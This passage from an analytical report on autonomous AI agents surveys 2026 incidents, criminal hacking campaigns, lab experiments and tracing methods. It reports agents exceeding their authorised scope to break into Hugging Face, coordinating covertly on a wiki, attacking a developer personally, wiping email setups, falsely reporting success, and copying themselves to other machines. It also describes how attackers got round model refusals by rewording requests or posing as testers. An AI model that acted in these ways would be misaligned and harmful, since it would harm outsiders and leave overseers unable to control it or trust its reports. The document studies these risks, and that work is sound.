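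Mitchell's claim that the systems did what they were asked is hardest to defend in the Hugging Face case. The instructions restricted the agents to one flaw in one program, and several agents wrote that they were going beyond that. The claim is more convincing in the case of Bird, who did ask to move up the list.

Her claim about human decisions is better supported, and the best evidence comes from OpenAI. An internal team noticed an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents using such a board to move through the company's network and decided to let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also ran the test without the safeguards it gives customers. It later repeated ExploitGym with the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software, and found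 that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI adds that its existing monitoring of agents' reasoning, which it had not switched on for these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI made these measurements itself, with hindsight. Even so, a hundredfold difference from changes around the model suggests that capability alone does not determine the harm.

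Shambaugh thinks the exact degree of autonomy matters little to anyone but safety researchers. Either the operator ordered the attack, which means one person can now produce personal attacks cheaply and without being traced, or nobody did, and software attacked a man because he was an obstacle to its task. A reader who commented on Shambaugh's blog objected that it matters a great deal who did it, because people can pass off deliberate abuse as a machine's malfunction. The objection is fair because, although the damage to the victim is the same either way, punishment is more likely to deter an operator who intended the attack.

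The agents chose the target themselves at Hugging Face, almost certainly at the gym, and probably in Shambaugh's case, but people made the decisions that allowed it. In a laboratory, a few employees make those decisions for tens of thousands of agents, and a company can change its rules in a week. People who run agents at home each decide separately, often with as little thought as "you respond, dont ask me". Mitchell may be right about who is responsible, but that gives nobody a way to influence a million operators at once. Russell's concern also becomes harder to manage as the number of agents grows, since a provider that releases a more capable model can upgrade many of them without their operators deciding anything.

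### Why three cases cannot give a rate

One solid case proves that something can happen, but not how often, and these cases are a poor sample because of how they came to light.

Each case became public because someone was unusually able or willing to report it. Bird wrote about his own agent's misbehaviour. The person it removed might have noticed a missing reservation but would have had little reason to suspect an AI agent. Hugging Face has a security team. Shambaugh already knew how OpenClaw worked, had taken his personal details off data brokers' sites, and could spend hours that day writing a reply. "The next thousand people won't be ready," he wrote. Agents may well have done similar things to people who never found out, or whom no journalist called.

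Selection also biases the published cases in the other direction. Editors prefer stories about agents taking revenge to stories about duplicate emails, so agents look more dramatic than they usually are. Details also change as the stories are retold. Bird's agent could book "weeks" ahead in some reports and "months" ahead in others, and Nolan dates the Hugging Face break-in to August.

Incident databases repeat these faults and add others. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news reports, and it has at least three entries on the German wiki. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the events to May 2023. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places them in spring 2024. Both dates are years too early. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate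 Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) treats the wiki incident and the attack on Hugging Face as one event. Counting the entries would therefore give three incidents, although there were two events.

Only the Hugging Face case has even a rough total to compare with the number of agents that attacked. About 700 of at least 20,000 agents joined the attack, or at most about 3.5%. But OpenAI had given many of them impossible tasks and switched off its usual safeguards, so this rate is poor evidence of how often an agent sorting email would do the same.

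Nobody knows even roughly how often ordinary background agents make decisions that go badly wrong. At the low estimate of 58 million decisions a day that affect outsiders, a rate of one in a million would mean about 21,000 incidents a year, and one in a billion would mean about 21. The few cases that reached the news in 2026 would fit the higher rate if almost every victim stayed silent or never noticed, and the lower rate if a fair number spoke up.

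## Case reports: attackers who leave the choice of target to agents

Unlike the operators in the cases above, criminals and spies ask their agents to harm people. Since late 2025, security researchers have described about a dozen of their campaigns. Most of these reports stress how little the attackers had to do once an attack had begun, but a person may still have chosen every victim.

### Attackers who named their targets

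*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed in September 2025 that a group it considers Chinese and state-sponsored was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to carry out the attacks. The group got into a handful of the targets. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the next step.

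Each campaign began when a human operator typed in a target, and Anthropic wrote in a shorter announcement that "the human operators chose the relevant targets". That puts the campaign at level one of target selection, at least in the choice of organisations. But once inside a network, Claude decided which computers and databases to try.

A year later, people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, whose methods Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine or military drones. The group also had AI collect public information and build lists of people to deceive by email, which moves the choice of individuals to level two.

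Criminals are likely to be more willing than spies to let agents choose targets, because a thief can take money from anyone, while a spy who wants one ministry's files gains nothing from attacking anyone else. The reports from 2026 are consistent with this.

### Attackers who named only a kind of target

In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found about two dozen criminal installations of Cairn, a free program for running teams of agents. Their operators had left them open to the internet, so Fagerland could watch. The busiest belonged to one Chinese-speaking hacker. According to *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, on 25 September this hacker used fewer than 100 Chinese characters to instruct agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October the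 agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. Reuters does not say whether the hacker or the agents drew up the list of shops.

Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, which comes to about $4 an attempt and $50 a break-in. By the cost threshold explained earlier, the hacker profits if break-ins yield more than $50 each on average, leaving aside labour and the cost of turning access into money. But some break-ins may have yielded nothing. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the hackers had entered a separate site that held only product support pages.

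A month later Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described exploit_agent, a system built by Russian-speaking hackers. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that several agents watch for security updates to widely used software, work out what each update fixes, and attack computers that haven't installed it. No person takes part in an intrusion. The system could attack anyone who is slow to update, yet the stolen data on its server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Most likely, the operator chose the kind of site and the agents picked the vulnerable ones. Matthews (2026) notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into.

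Whether this was the first fully automated attack depends on the definition. Fagerland had already said in October that agents were completing intrusions without human help. Google's claim covers finding flaws as well as exploiting them.

Attackers also set broad objectives in Artex, a free program meant for testing the security of one's own systems. The security company Check Point found 1,608 live installations on the public internet, ten of which exposed their full databases, including the operators' instructions. Gibson (2026) reports in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* that operators typically set a goal and then did little more than ask about progress. Most were after a type of business, such as cryptocurrency services or gambling sites, rather than a single organisation.

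One cryptocurrency campaign on Artex had 292 objectives. Its agents produced 400,791 messages, an average of almost 1,400 per objective, with no further input from the operator. They reported 230 findings but earned nothing. Agents sometimes mistook a successful response to a request for proof that they had stolen the money.

### Agents that found the targets themselves

The clearest case of an agent choosing its own target dates from July 2026. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research arm, studied a Chinese-speaking operator who ran Hermes, a rival to OpenClaw, on a DeepSeek model and sent it orders through Telegram. Working from a single instruction, the agent searched for vulnerable systems and began attacks on its own. One attempt failed, according to Cybersecurity Dive. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* recounts that the agent then compared other flaws by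 their severity and by how widely the software was used. It chose n8n, an office automation program, and wrote, "The n8n one with 258 stars and CVSS 10.0 looks extremely promising!" (CVSS is a standard severity score out of 10.)

This is level three. Another agent that ranked the same public list of flaws by severity and popularity would probably pick the same software, so agents' choices could become correlated.

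The agent was better at finding targets than at breaking into them. According to IT Brew, the operator tried to break into more than 460 targets, using both automated and manual work, and Unit 42 could confirm only three successes. Unit 42 attributes the confirmed results to the manual work.

An agent that Symantec caught in the summer of 2026 had instructions that gave it even wider freedom. It was allowed to scan the internet for victims and take up to 100,000 actions without approval, according to Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. The agent ran on other people's models, and Symantec caught it with a decoy that looked like one of them. The decoy recorded the instructions but did not run the agent's tools, so the case is good evidence of how the agent was designed, but not of what it could achieve.

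*BOSSAI*, by the security company Acronis, describes a lone operator in Taiwan whose 12 agents went after hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, from banks and universities to emergency services. Acronis could find no clear aim beyond breaking into as many as possible. It confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services and the theft of medical data, which makes this one of the more harmful campaigns on record. Because the operator had told the agents not to interrupt, they made decisions that a person would normally make, such as passing over a Honduran military base they considered out of scope. In the gym and Hugging Face cases, agents went further than their operators wanted, but the agents in this case were probably more restrained than their operator.

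CloudSEK, an Indian security company, found one operator whose agents attacked vulnerable systems anywhere on the internet and, at the same time, stole from cryptocurrency organisations in a targeted campaign.

It is unclear whether agents chose the targets in an attack that used CyberStrikeAI, another free testing program. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Trend found a server where the program had divided the attack among 44 agents. The agents tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and produced a report on each in the same format. Trend found target lists on the servers it examined but did not establish whether a person or an agent had compiled them. It also studied two other campaigns against Japan. A person led one with a model's help,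 and in the other the operator used AI only to write tools, so a headline about an "AI attack" may describe one that involved no agents.

The table orders the main campaigns by level of target selection. A question mark means that the level is an inference from incomplete evidence.

| Level | Campaign | Operators and agents | Targets | Degree of automation | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Espionage with Claude Code | One state-backed group; number of agents unknown | About 30 organisations | Agents did 80 to 90% of tactical work; people approved major steps | A handful of breaches |
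| 2? | Online shops, using Cairn | One person; number of agents unknown | Over 1,200 websites | Almost complete after one short set of instructions | Over 100 companies breached |
| 2? | exploit_agent | Russian-speaking hackers; several agents | French websites; number unknown | No person involved in intrusions | Data stolen; number of victims unknown |
| 2? | Cryptocurrency campaign, using Artex | Number of operators and agents unknown | 292 objectives | No prompts after the first goals | 230 findings, no money |
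| 2 or 3? | BOSSAI | One person; 12 agents | Hundreds of organisations in 11 countries | Agents told not to bother the operator | Breaches at universities and emergency services |
| 3, in part | Hermes with DeepSeek | One operator; one main agent | Over 460 | Agent found targets and began attacks; operator did some by hand | Three confirmed breaches |
| 3 | Agent on hijacked models | Operators unknown; one agent caught | Unknown | Up to 100,000 actions without approval | None observed |
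| Unclear | CyberStrikeAI | One operator; 44 agents | At least 19 organisations | Most of the attack, including reports | Tests for weaknesses; no confirmed breaches |

None of these campaigns clearly reaches level four, where an agent acts on someone unconnected with its task. If an operator wants to break into anything vulnerable, almost everyone is connected with the task.

### Many attempts and many mistakes

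One person or a small group was behind most of these campaigns. In another of Google's cases, a criminal used a chatbot and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in less than six hours, according to ITPro. Anthropic reports that lone operators sustained campaigns against several victims at once, which would have taken many skilled people a year earlier.

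Working at this speed makes the agents noisy. Google's analysts found that the automated tools leave obvious traces even when they succeed, and *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes distinct traces in several campaigns that Unit 42 tracked. Some of the agents' mistakes hurt the attacker directly. The Hermes agent started a file server in its own home folder, which made its operator's files public. BOSSAI's agents invented results and overwhelmed their operator with data. Claude told the spies of 2025 that it had obtained logins, but the logins didn't work.

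Carlini and colleagues argued that mistakes hardly matter to a criminal. That seems right for the hacker with 1,200 shops, who still has 100 left if 1,100 of them notice and lock the hacker out. But a spy who alarms the one ministry that matters has lost the campaign. The risk of detection is therefore another reason why people with particular targets control their agents more closely.

The agents mostly used known weaknesses. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said that attackers "are still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and at a larger scale. When many attackers go after the same flaws, they also get in each other's way. After the developers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most of them did not work, and AI had probably written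 them. The server that held exploit_agent also held a script for deleting rival attackers' tools from a victim's computer. This is the crowding that Florêncio and Herley predicted would happen when many attackers have the same idea, although criminals fought over hacked computers long before language models.

### Other people's models

Most of these agents depended on models that somebody else hosted. The 2025 spies used Claude, the Cairn hacker used DeepSeek and Claude Code, and exploit_agent combined leading commercial models with local ones. The ten Artex installations used mainly Chinese models, most often from DeepSeek's Flash family.

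The experience of BOSSAI's operator shows why attackers prefer hosted models. Commercial models helped to build the system but refused to attack anyone, and Chinese models responded with lectures on the law. The operator then turned to local models altered not to refuse. These did the work, but less effectively and with many mistakes.

Refusals do not reliably stop attackers, however. On the Artex installations, Check Point saw safeguards respond only when an operator used Claude Opus 5.5, and that operator switched to a more permissive Chinese model. The spies of 2025 told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. BOSSAI's operator gave no proof that the work was legal, despite repeated demands for it. Acronis points out that nobody knows how the models would have responded to a forged letter of authorisation.

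Attackers also steal access to models. According to *Google says autonomous AI tools can now exploit fresh patches in minutes* (Udinmwen, 2026), criminals have run up bills of $100,000 a day on hijacked cloud accounts and resold the tokens. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October an attacker used an AI agent to break into accounts at the coding service OpenCode and spent their owners' money, as much as $1,700 in some cases. Another criminal used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack more organisations. Attackers who steal access don't pay for the model, so even more people are worth attacking. Stealing access also hides the attacker, because the provider's records show the paying customer's account.

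### How far this is from millions of agents

The campaigns described here involve roughly 40 operators or groups, if each exposed installation of Cairn and Artex counts as one. The real number is certainly higher. Anthropic alone banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, though one person can hold several accounts. The 1,608 Artex installations Check Point reported include some that people use for legitimate tests. Even a few thousand criminal operators would be very few compared with the people who run ordinary agents.

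The most prolific hacker's agents tried about 57 new sites a day. A million such hackers would be needed to reach the section on measurements' low estimate of 58 million decisions a day that affect outsiders. This comparison makes the hacker's activity look too small, because it leaves out the many smaller choices the agents made within each site, while the estimate includes harmless decisions such as whom to ask for a quote.

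These operators also intend the harm their agents do, which makes each choice of target far more dangerous. The hypothetical million agents in the theory section caused about 100 incidents a day by accident, with one decision in a million leading to an incident. The Cairn hacker caused about as many in three weeks, with about one target in 12 leading to an incident. About twenty people like this would cause as many incidents a day as a million operators who mean no harm.

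The campaigns are good evidence that one person can direct agents against many victims with little effort. But each group of agents had one owner and one purpose, so the campaigns provide little evidence of how large numbers of independent agents behave.

### Who finds the attacks, and how

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell defences. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces the findings and promotes Google's AI defence product on the same page. Dekel and Fakterman's article lists more than a dozen Palo Alto Networks products at the top. In its account of the 2025 campaign, Anthropic argues that the abilities the spies misused make Claude crucial for defence.

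This gives the companies a reason to stress what is new and alarming, but it doesn't make their findings false. Details that work against the sales pitch, such as the Artex campaign earning nothing or Hultquist's remark about known flaws, deserve more trust. Anthropic also says its 2026 cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. The Cairn campaign has the best outside support, because Reuters identified the victims from the hacker's records and several companies confirmed an incident.

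The way researchers find these campaigns probably biases the evidence more than advertising does. Google, NorForge, Unit 42, Check Point, Trend and CloudSEK all relied on servers that attackers or their agents had left open. These servers often contain the operator's exact instructions, but they belong to careless people. Anthropic can see only what happens on Claude, and Symantec's decoy can catch only agents that come looking for a model to steal. A careful attacker who secured the server and ran an open-weight model on their own hardware would probably escape all of these methods. The reported failures and mistakes may therefore be more common among attackers who are detected than among attackers in general.

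### Fraud and harassment

There are few documented cases of fraud or harassment run by agents. Almost every campaign described here is a break-in, and none shows an agent choosing people to defraud or harass.

Some cases come close to fraud. Anthropic lists scams among the misuse it stopped and mentions a network of fake dating apps, but a model can help build such an app without deciding whom to deceive. The Russian group used AI to send deceptive emails and watch for people who fell for them, but its purpose was espionage. CyberStrikeAI could produce fake login pages in Japanese.

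The gap doesn't show that such fraud is rare. Security companies study hacked computers and exposed servers, but a scam may consist only of messages. The victim has no easy way to tell whether a person or an agent wrote them. In theory, fraud suits agents at levels two and three, because a scammer, like a thief, can take money from anyone.

Harassment is different because a person with a grudge can name the target. Cheap agents would then save that person labour but wouldn't choose whom to attack. The best-documented personal attack by an agent is still MJ Rathbun's on Shambaugh.

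## Experiments: what agents do when tested, and what each attempt costs

Most of the criminals in the last section were discovered because they left a server open, so their success rates may not be typical. In a laboratory, researchers can choose the targets, repeat each attempt and count the failures. Their experiments have measured how often an attempt succeeds and what it costs, the two numbers an attacker needs for the cost rule. It is harder to measure how often an agent harms someone without being told to, because a rate that matters across millions of agents can be too small to show up in a test of ordinary size.

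### Breaking into 300 servers

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, built 300 servers and had 19 models try to take control of them. Each server ran one program with a publicly known flaw, alongside one or three up-to-date programs with no known flaws. The agent had some standard security tools, the server's address and a prompt that described the test as authorised. Nobody told it which programs the server ran or where the flaw was. The researchers stopped each attempt after a set limit, such as 40 minutes or 40 steps. They checked whether the agent had a working command line on the server rather than relying on its report.

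Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, taking over 69.3% of the servers with one extra program and 68.7% of those with three. Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind at 68.0% and 66.0%. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, reached 53.3% and 51.3%, and the weakest of the 19 models, Qwen2.5-72B from September 2024, reached 12.0% and 10.7%. An attacker who uses the best open-weight model to avoid being watched by a provider therefore scores only about a quarter lower than with the best model overall.

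These percentages may overstate the *p* in the cost rule, because each model had three tries at every server and needed only one success. Gemini's success rate per try was between 23%, if it succeeded only once on each server it took over, and 69%, if it succeeded on all three tries. An attacker can count on 69% only by paying for up to three tries at each server.

The servers also had only 30 different flaws among them, with ten servers for each, so a model that couldn't handle one flaw would tend to fail on all ten servers that had it. Luo and colleagues chose flaws that they could reproduce reliably and that gave an attacker full control.

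Much of the outcome depended on the tools. The researchers traced 46% of the failures to tools that weren't up to the job and 42% to models using the tools badly. In one successful attack, Gemini exploited a flaw that became public after its training data ended. It could do so because the attack toolkit already contained a program for that flaw. When someone adds a new attack to a public toolkit, every agent that uses the toolkit can attack more machines, without any change to the models.

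All 19 models date from 2025 or earlier. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September 2026, reports 100% on ExploitBench, another test of hacking ability. The best current models would very probably beat 69.3% on the same servers.

### What counts as a success

A model's success rate can depend heavily on which goal is measured. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran four models 100 times each against the same machine, which had several ways in. Gemini Flash-Lite broke in through the database in 92 of its runs but read the stored login details in only two. That made it the best of the four at getting into the database but the worst at obtaining the logins.

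Agents are also unreliable judges of their own work. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) tested several hacking systems, which reported 132 successes in 360 runs. A manual audit confirmed 69. An operator who believed the reports would think the systems succeeded almost twice as often as they did. The cryptocurrency thieves whose agents reported stealing money that never arrived had the same problem. However, the auditors also rejected results that an agent had guessed or reached by an invalid route, and some of those would still be useful to a thief.

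### Did the contract scan pay for itself?

Unlike these tests, a project that Anthropic published in December 2025 measured how much money agents could steal. Xiao, Killian and colleagues studied smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency according to fixed rules. The code is public, and a flaw often lets a thief take the money directly. Researchers can copy the blockchain into a simulator, let an agent attack the copy, and see exactly how much it would have stolen.

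The test used 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models, with eight tries each, together found working attacks on 207 of them, worth $550.1 million in simulation. That total isn't an estimate of profit, because every contract had a known flaw and the models may have read about some of the thefts in training. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 13 of 20 contracts exploited after its training data ended, worth $3.7 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of everything the models took from this later group.

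The next test was closer to what a thief would face. Xiao and colleagues started with 9.4 million recently deployed contracts and kept those that issued a standard type of token, had published source code, had traded in the previous month and had at least $1,000 available to trade. This left 2,849, none with a known flaw. GPT-5 examined each one once, at an average cost of $1.22 per contract. It found two flaws, and its attacks on them would have brought in $3,694.

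The model use cost $3,476, so the scan made a profit of $218, a return of about 6%. At $50 an hour, that would pay for a little over four hours of labour, far less than it takes to build such a system, although a thief could reuse the system on the next batch of contracts. Under the cost rule, an attempt at $1.22 with two successes in 2,849 is profitable only if a success brings in more than $1,738, and the average here was $1,847.

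This narrow profit depended on reaching both flaws first. One was worth about $2,500 and the other about $1,200, so losing either to a rival would have turned the profit into a loss. Someone acting in good faith did rescue the money in the first contract and return it to its owners, and a real thief took about $1,000 through the second flaw four days after the agent found it. With only two finds, the result also depends on luck. If scans of this size find two flaws on average, the next one would find one or none about 41% of the time. But the first contract had been worth nearly $19,000 to an attacker a few months earlier, and one find like that would pay for five such scans.

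Claude Sonnet 4.5 scanned the same contracts and found the same two flaws. That may only mean there were no others these models could find. Still, two thieves using models from different companies would have targeted the same two contracts.

Xiao and colleagues expect the cost to fall. Over four generations of Claude, the typical number of tokens needed for a successful attack dropped by about 70%. If the cost of the whole scan fell by as much, it would cost about $1,040 and earn about $2,650. However, the 70% figure comes only from attacks that worked, and almost all of the scan's cost came from contracts where the agent found nothing.

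### Copying themselves to other machines

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that runs it as an agent. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests.

| Model | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
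| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, open-weight | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents installed a Qwen model instead, because the developers of Claude and GPT keep those models' files to themselves. The success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

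Air and colleagues found that the refusals were inconsistent and that rewording the request could get round them. The first column therefore better shows what a persistent attacker could achieve, and the second what happens on a single try.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't establish a success rate. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the next step and 6% for the one after, with a different flaw at each step.

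The targets were deliberately easy. Each had one simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and the vulnerable application stored a login for the whole machine, which real applications rarely do. The prompt named the machine to attack, and each machine had a graphics chip powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, since few servers on the internet have such chips.

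Copying is cheap when a target is available. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If failures take as long as successes and one attempt in three works, a new copy costs 1.5 to 3 hours of machine time, or $1.50 to $6. A stolen machine of the same kind would provide that much machine time within three hours.

Companies typically take much longer to notice an intruder, with Air and colleagues citing a median of ten days. If defenders removed half of the copies every ten days and each copy made one attempt an hour, the population in the growth model described earlier would grow as long as more than about one attempt in 350 succeeded. The experiment doesn't show whether agents could reach that rate, because they didn't have to find their own targets.

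### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants with ordinary duties, whereas researchers in the tests described so far ordered the agents to attack. In February 2026, the researchers set up six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could run any command on its own virtual machine, manage email accounts, rewrite its own instructions, and talk to its owner and other people on a chat server. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail, and found at least ten serious security breaches.

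The agents did most of what strangers asked, as long as the request didn't look harmful. A researcher who owned none of the agents claimed to be in a hurry, and one agent provided a list of 124 emails, mostly other people's, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to give out a social security number from an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it with the number, a bank account and medical details still in it.

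The agents could also do great damage while carrying out a small task. A researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret, but it had no tool for doing so. After the researcher kept pressing and twice approved a drastic alternative, the agent wiped its own email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email on the provider's website. The agent then posted about the episode on Moltbook, and an agent from outside the laboratory put it on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password.

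Some tasks had no set end, as when a researcher asked two agents to reply to each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens, and began designing a system for coordinating agents. Those tokens would cost $3 at the highest price quoted earlier, and one agent's idle checks use more tokens in a day, so an owner would be unlikely to notice the charge on a bill. In another test, an agent that had agreed to watch a file left two programs running with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete.

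In all these cases, a researcher was trying to cause trouble. Two smaller failures are more relevant to ordinary use because they happened without anyone trying to cause them. One owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it answered the same emails over and over because the instruction didn't include a stopping condition. Another agent published an account of its first week that named six researchers without asking them. Neither failure did much harm, but a million owners might well give their agents the same email instruction.

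Shapira and colleagues did not set out to estimate a failure rate, and their study gives none. They wanted to show that serious failures could happen, for which one example is enough. They also describe failed attempts, including one in which the agent refused to help fake an email's sender. A later version of the paper adds that the setup ignored OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. This limits what the results show about a careful owner's agent, though plenty of owners ignore such advice.

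However, the agents rarely took the initiative. They kept asking for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act on their own, and seldom scheduled work for themselves. Faults in the scheduling software explain part of this, but the agents behaved much the same after an update fixed them. An agent like MJ Rathbun, which found its own projects and wrote its own attack, may need an owner who pushes it to act that way.

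### How often agents exceed their instructions

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards that customers get, did so 48% of the time, and OpenAI reports a rate of 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

Neither figure is a rate for everyday work. The 48% comes from tasks chosen to tempt the model, with the safeguards off, much as in the original incident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists what is probably the same test, in which the model should leave a decoy system alone while it works on hard ExploitGym problems. A model could pass this test and still mishandle a customer's files. The card covers behaviour in realistic work environments and unintended communication between agents as separate subjects.

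As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. A result of 0% in a thousand trials therefore leaves room for a rate of up to 0.3%. At the low estimate of 58 million decisions a day that affect outsiders, a 0.3% rate would mean 174,000 incidents a day. The real number should be far lower, because most of those decisions are nothing like an impossible hacking task, but a thousand trials would be too few to confirm that. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

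The rate also applies only to one version of one model. OpenAI has already released a successor, described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, while many operators still use older or cheaper models. If 1% of agents ran a model that oversteps on 48% of impossible tasks, and the rest never overstepped, agents would still overstep on about one impossible task in 200.

The evidence on whether models copy themselves without being told to is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tried to do so under pressure, when they had control of a cluster of computers. They also cite the UK AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as the models' measured ability to copy themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models' inclination to copy themselves evidently doesn't rise with their ability, so a high score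 on the self-copying test is weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would try.

### From the laboratory to the open internet

All 300 servers in the first test had a flaw, so the test measured how well an agent attacks a vulnerable machine, not how often it comes across one. Real attackers do much worse. The Cairn hacker's agents broke into about one online shop in 12, and the Hermes operator had far less success. Luo and colleagues point out that real networks have decoys and active defences, and that getting a command line on one machine is only the first step in a damaging attack.

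Suppose that one server in 100 has a flaw like those in the test, and that an attempt costs $1.22, as in the contract scan. If attacks on the vulnerable servers succeed 23 to 69% of the time, then by the cost rule a victim would have to be worth roughly $180 to $530 to the attacker. That is low enough to include many small businesses. It is also well below the $1,738 for contracts with no known flaw, which helps explain why attackers prefer old flaws to new ones.

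Laboratory tests can also underestimate what agents can do. Luo and colleagues gave every model the same general tools and a short time limit, but a criminal can add better tools, allow more time and keep whatever works. The models in the contract scan are more than a year old.

The largest limitation of these experiments is how few agents they ran. Luo and colleagues tested one agent at a time, Air and colleagues' longest chain had four machines, and Shapira and colleagues ran six agents. Multiplying a rate from such tests by a million assumes that agents don't affect one another. But at Hugging Face, most of the agents on the message board joined the attack only after one of them had found a way in, which no test of a single agent could have predicted.

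The step-by-step tests that Crawley and Tanaka propose could also measure this effect. Researchers would give the same impossible task to groups of 1, 10 and 100 agents that can read one another's messages, and record how the share of agents that overstep changes with group size. A small version, with 100 repetitions of the 100-agent test, would cost about $12,000 if each agent's run cost as much as checking one contract.

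## Tracing and monitoring: what can be seen, and by whom

Researchers who run agents in a laboratory can see both what an agent does and the model calls behind it. Outside the laboratory, this information is split between different people. The victim sees the act, and perhaps a username or an internet address, but not whose agent it was. The model provider knows which customer's account made each model call. Its log may record a request to send an email, but not whether the email arrived or how it affected the person who read it. The operator could see both the act and the model calls but may not be looking. Of the 30 agent products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 12 gave users no way to monitor usage, or only a notice when they reached a limit.

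### How two investigations met

After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, each company held half of the evidence for several days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. Hugging Face still didn't know which model was responsible, or whether any provider was hosting it. The hosted models it first tried blocked its requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines.

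The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The alert OpenAI received on 19 July was about odd activity inside its own network, and nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins while responding to the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

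The companies made the connection because both had security staff working on the problem and the agents had left matching traces at each. The stranger who lost a place in the gym queue had no security staff to investigate and no matching traces to compare.

### Putting a signal in the provider's logs

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to make this connection on purpose. They accept that investigators can already trace a single incident through platform records, payments and court orders. But each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, and agents could cause incidents faster than people can investigate them.

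Suppose an agent keeps sending someone abusive messages. The procedure would run as follows:

1. The victim reports the messages to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
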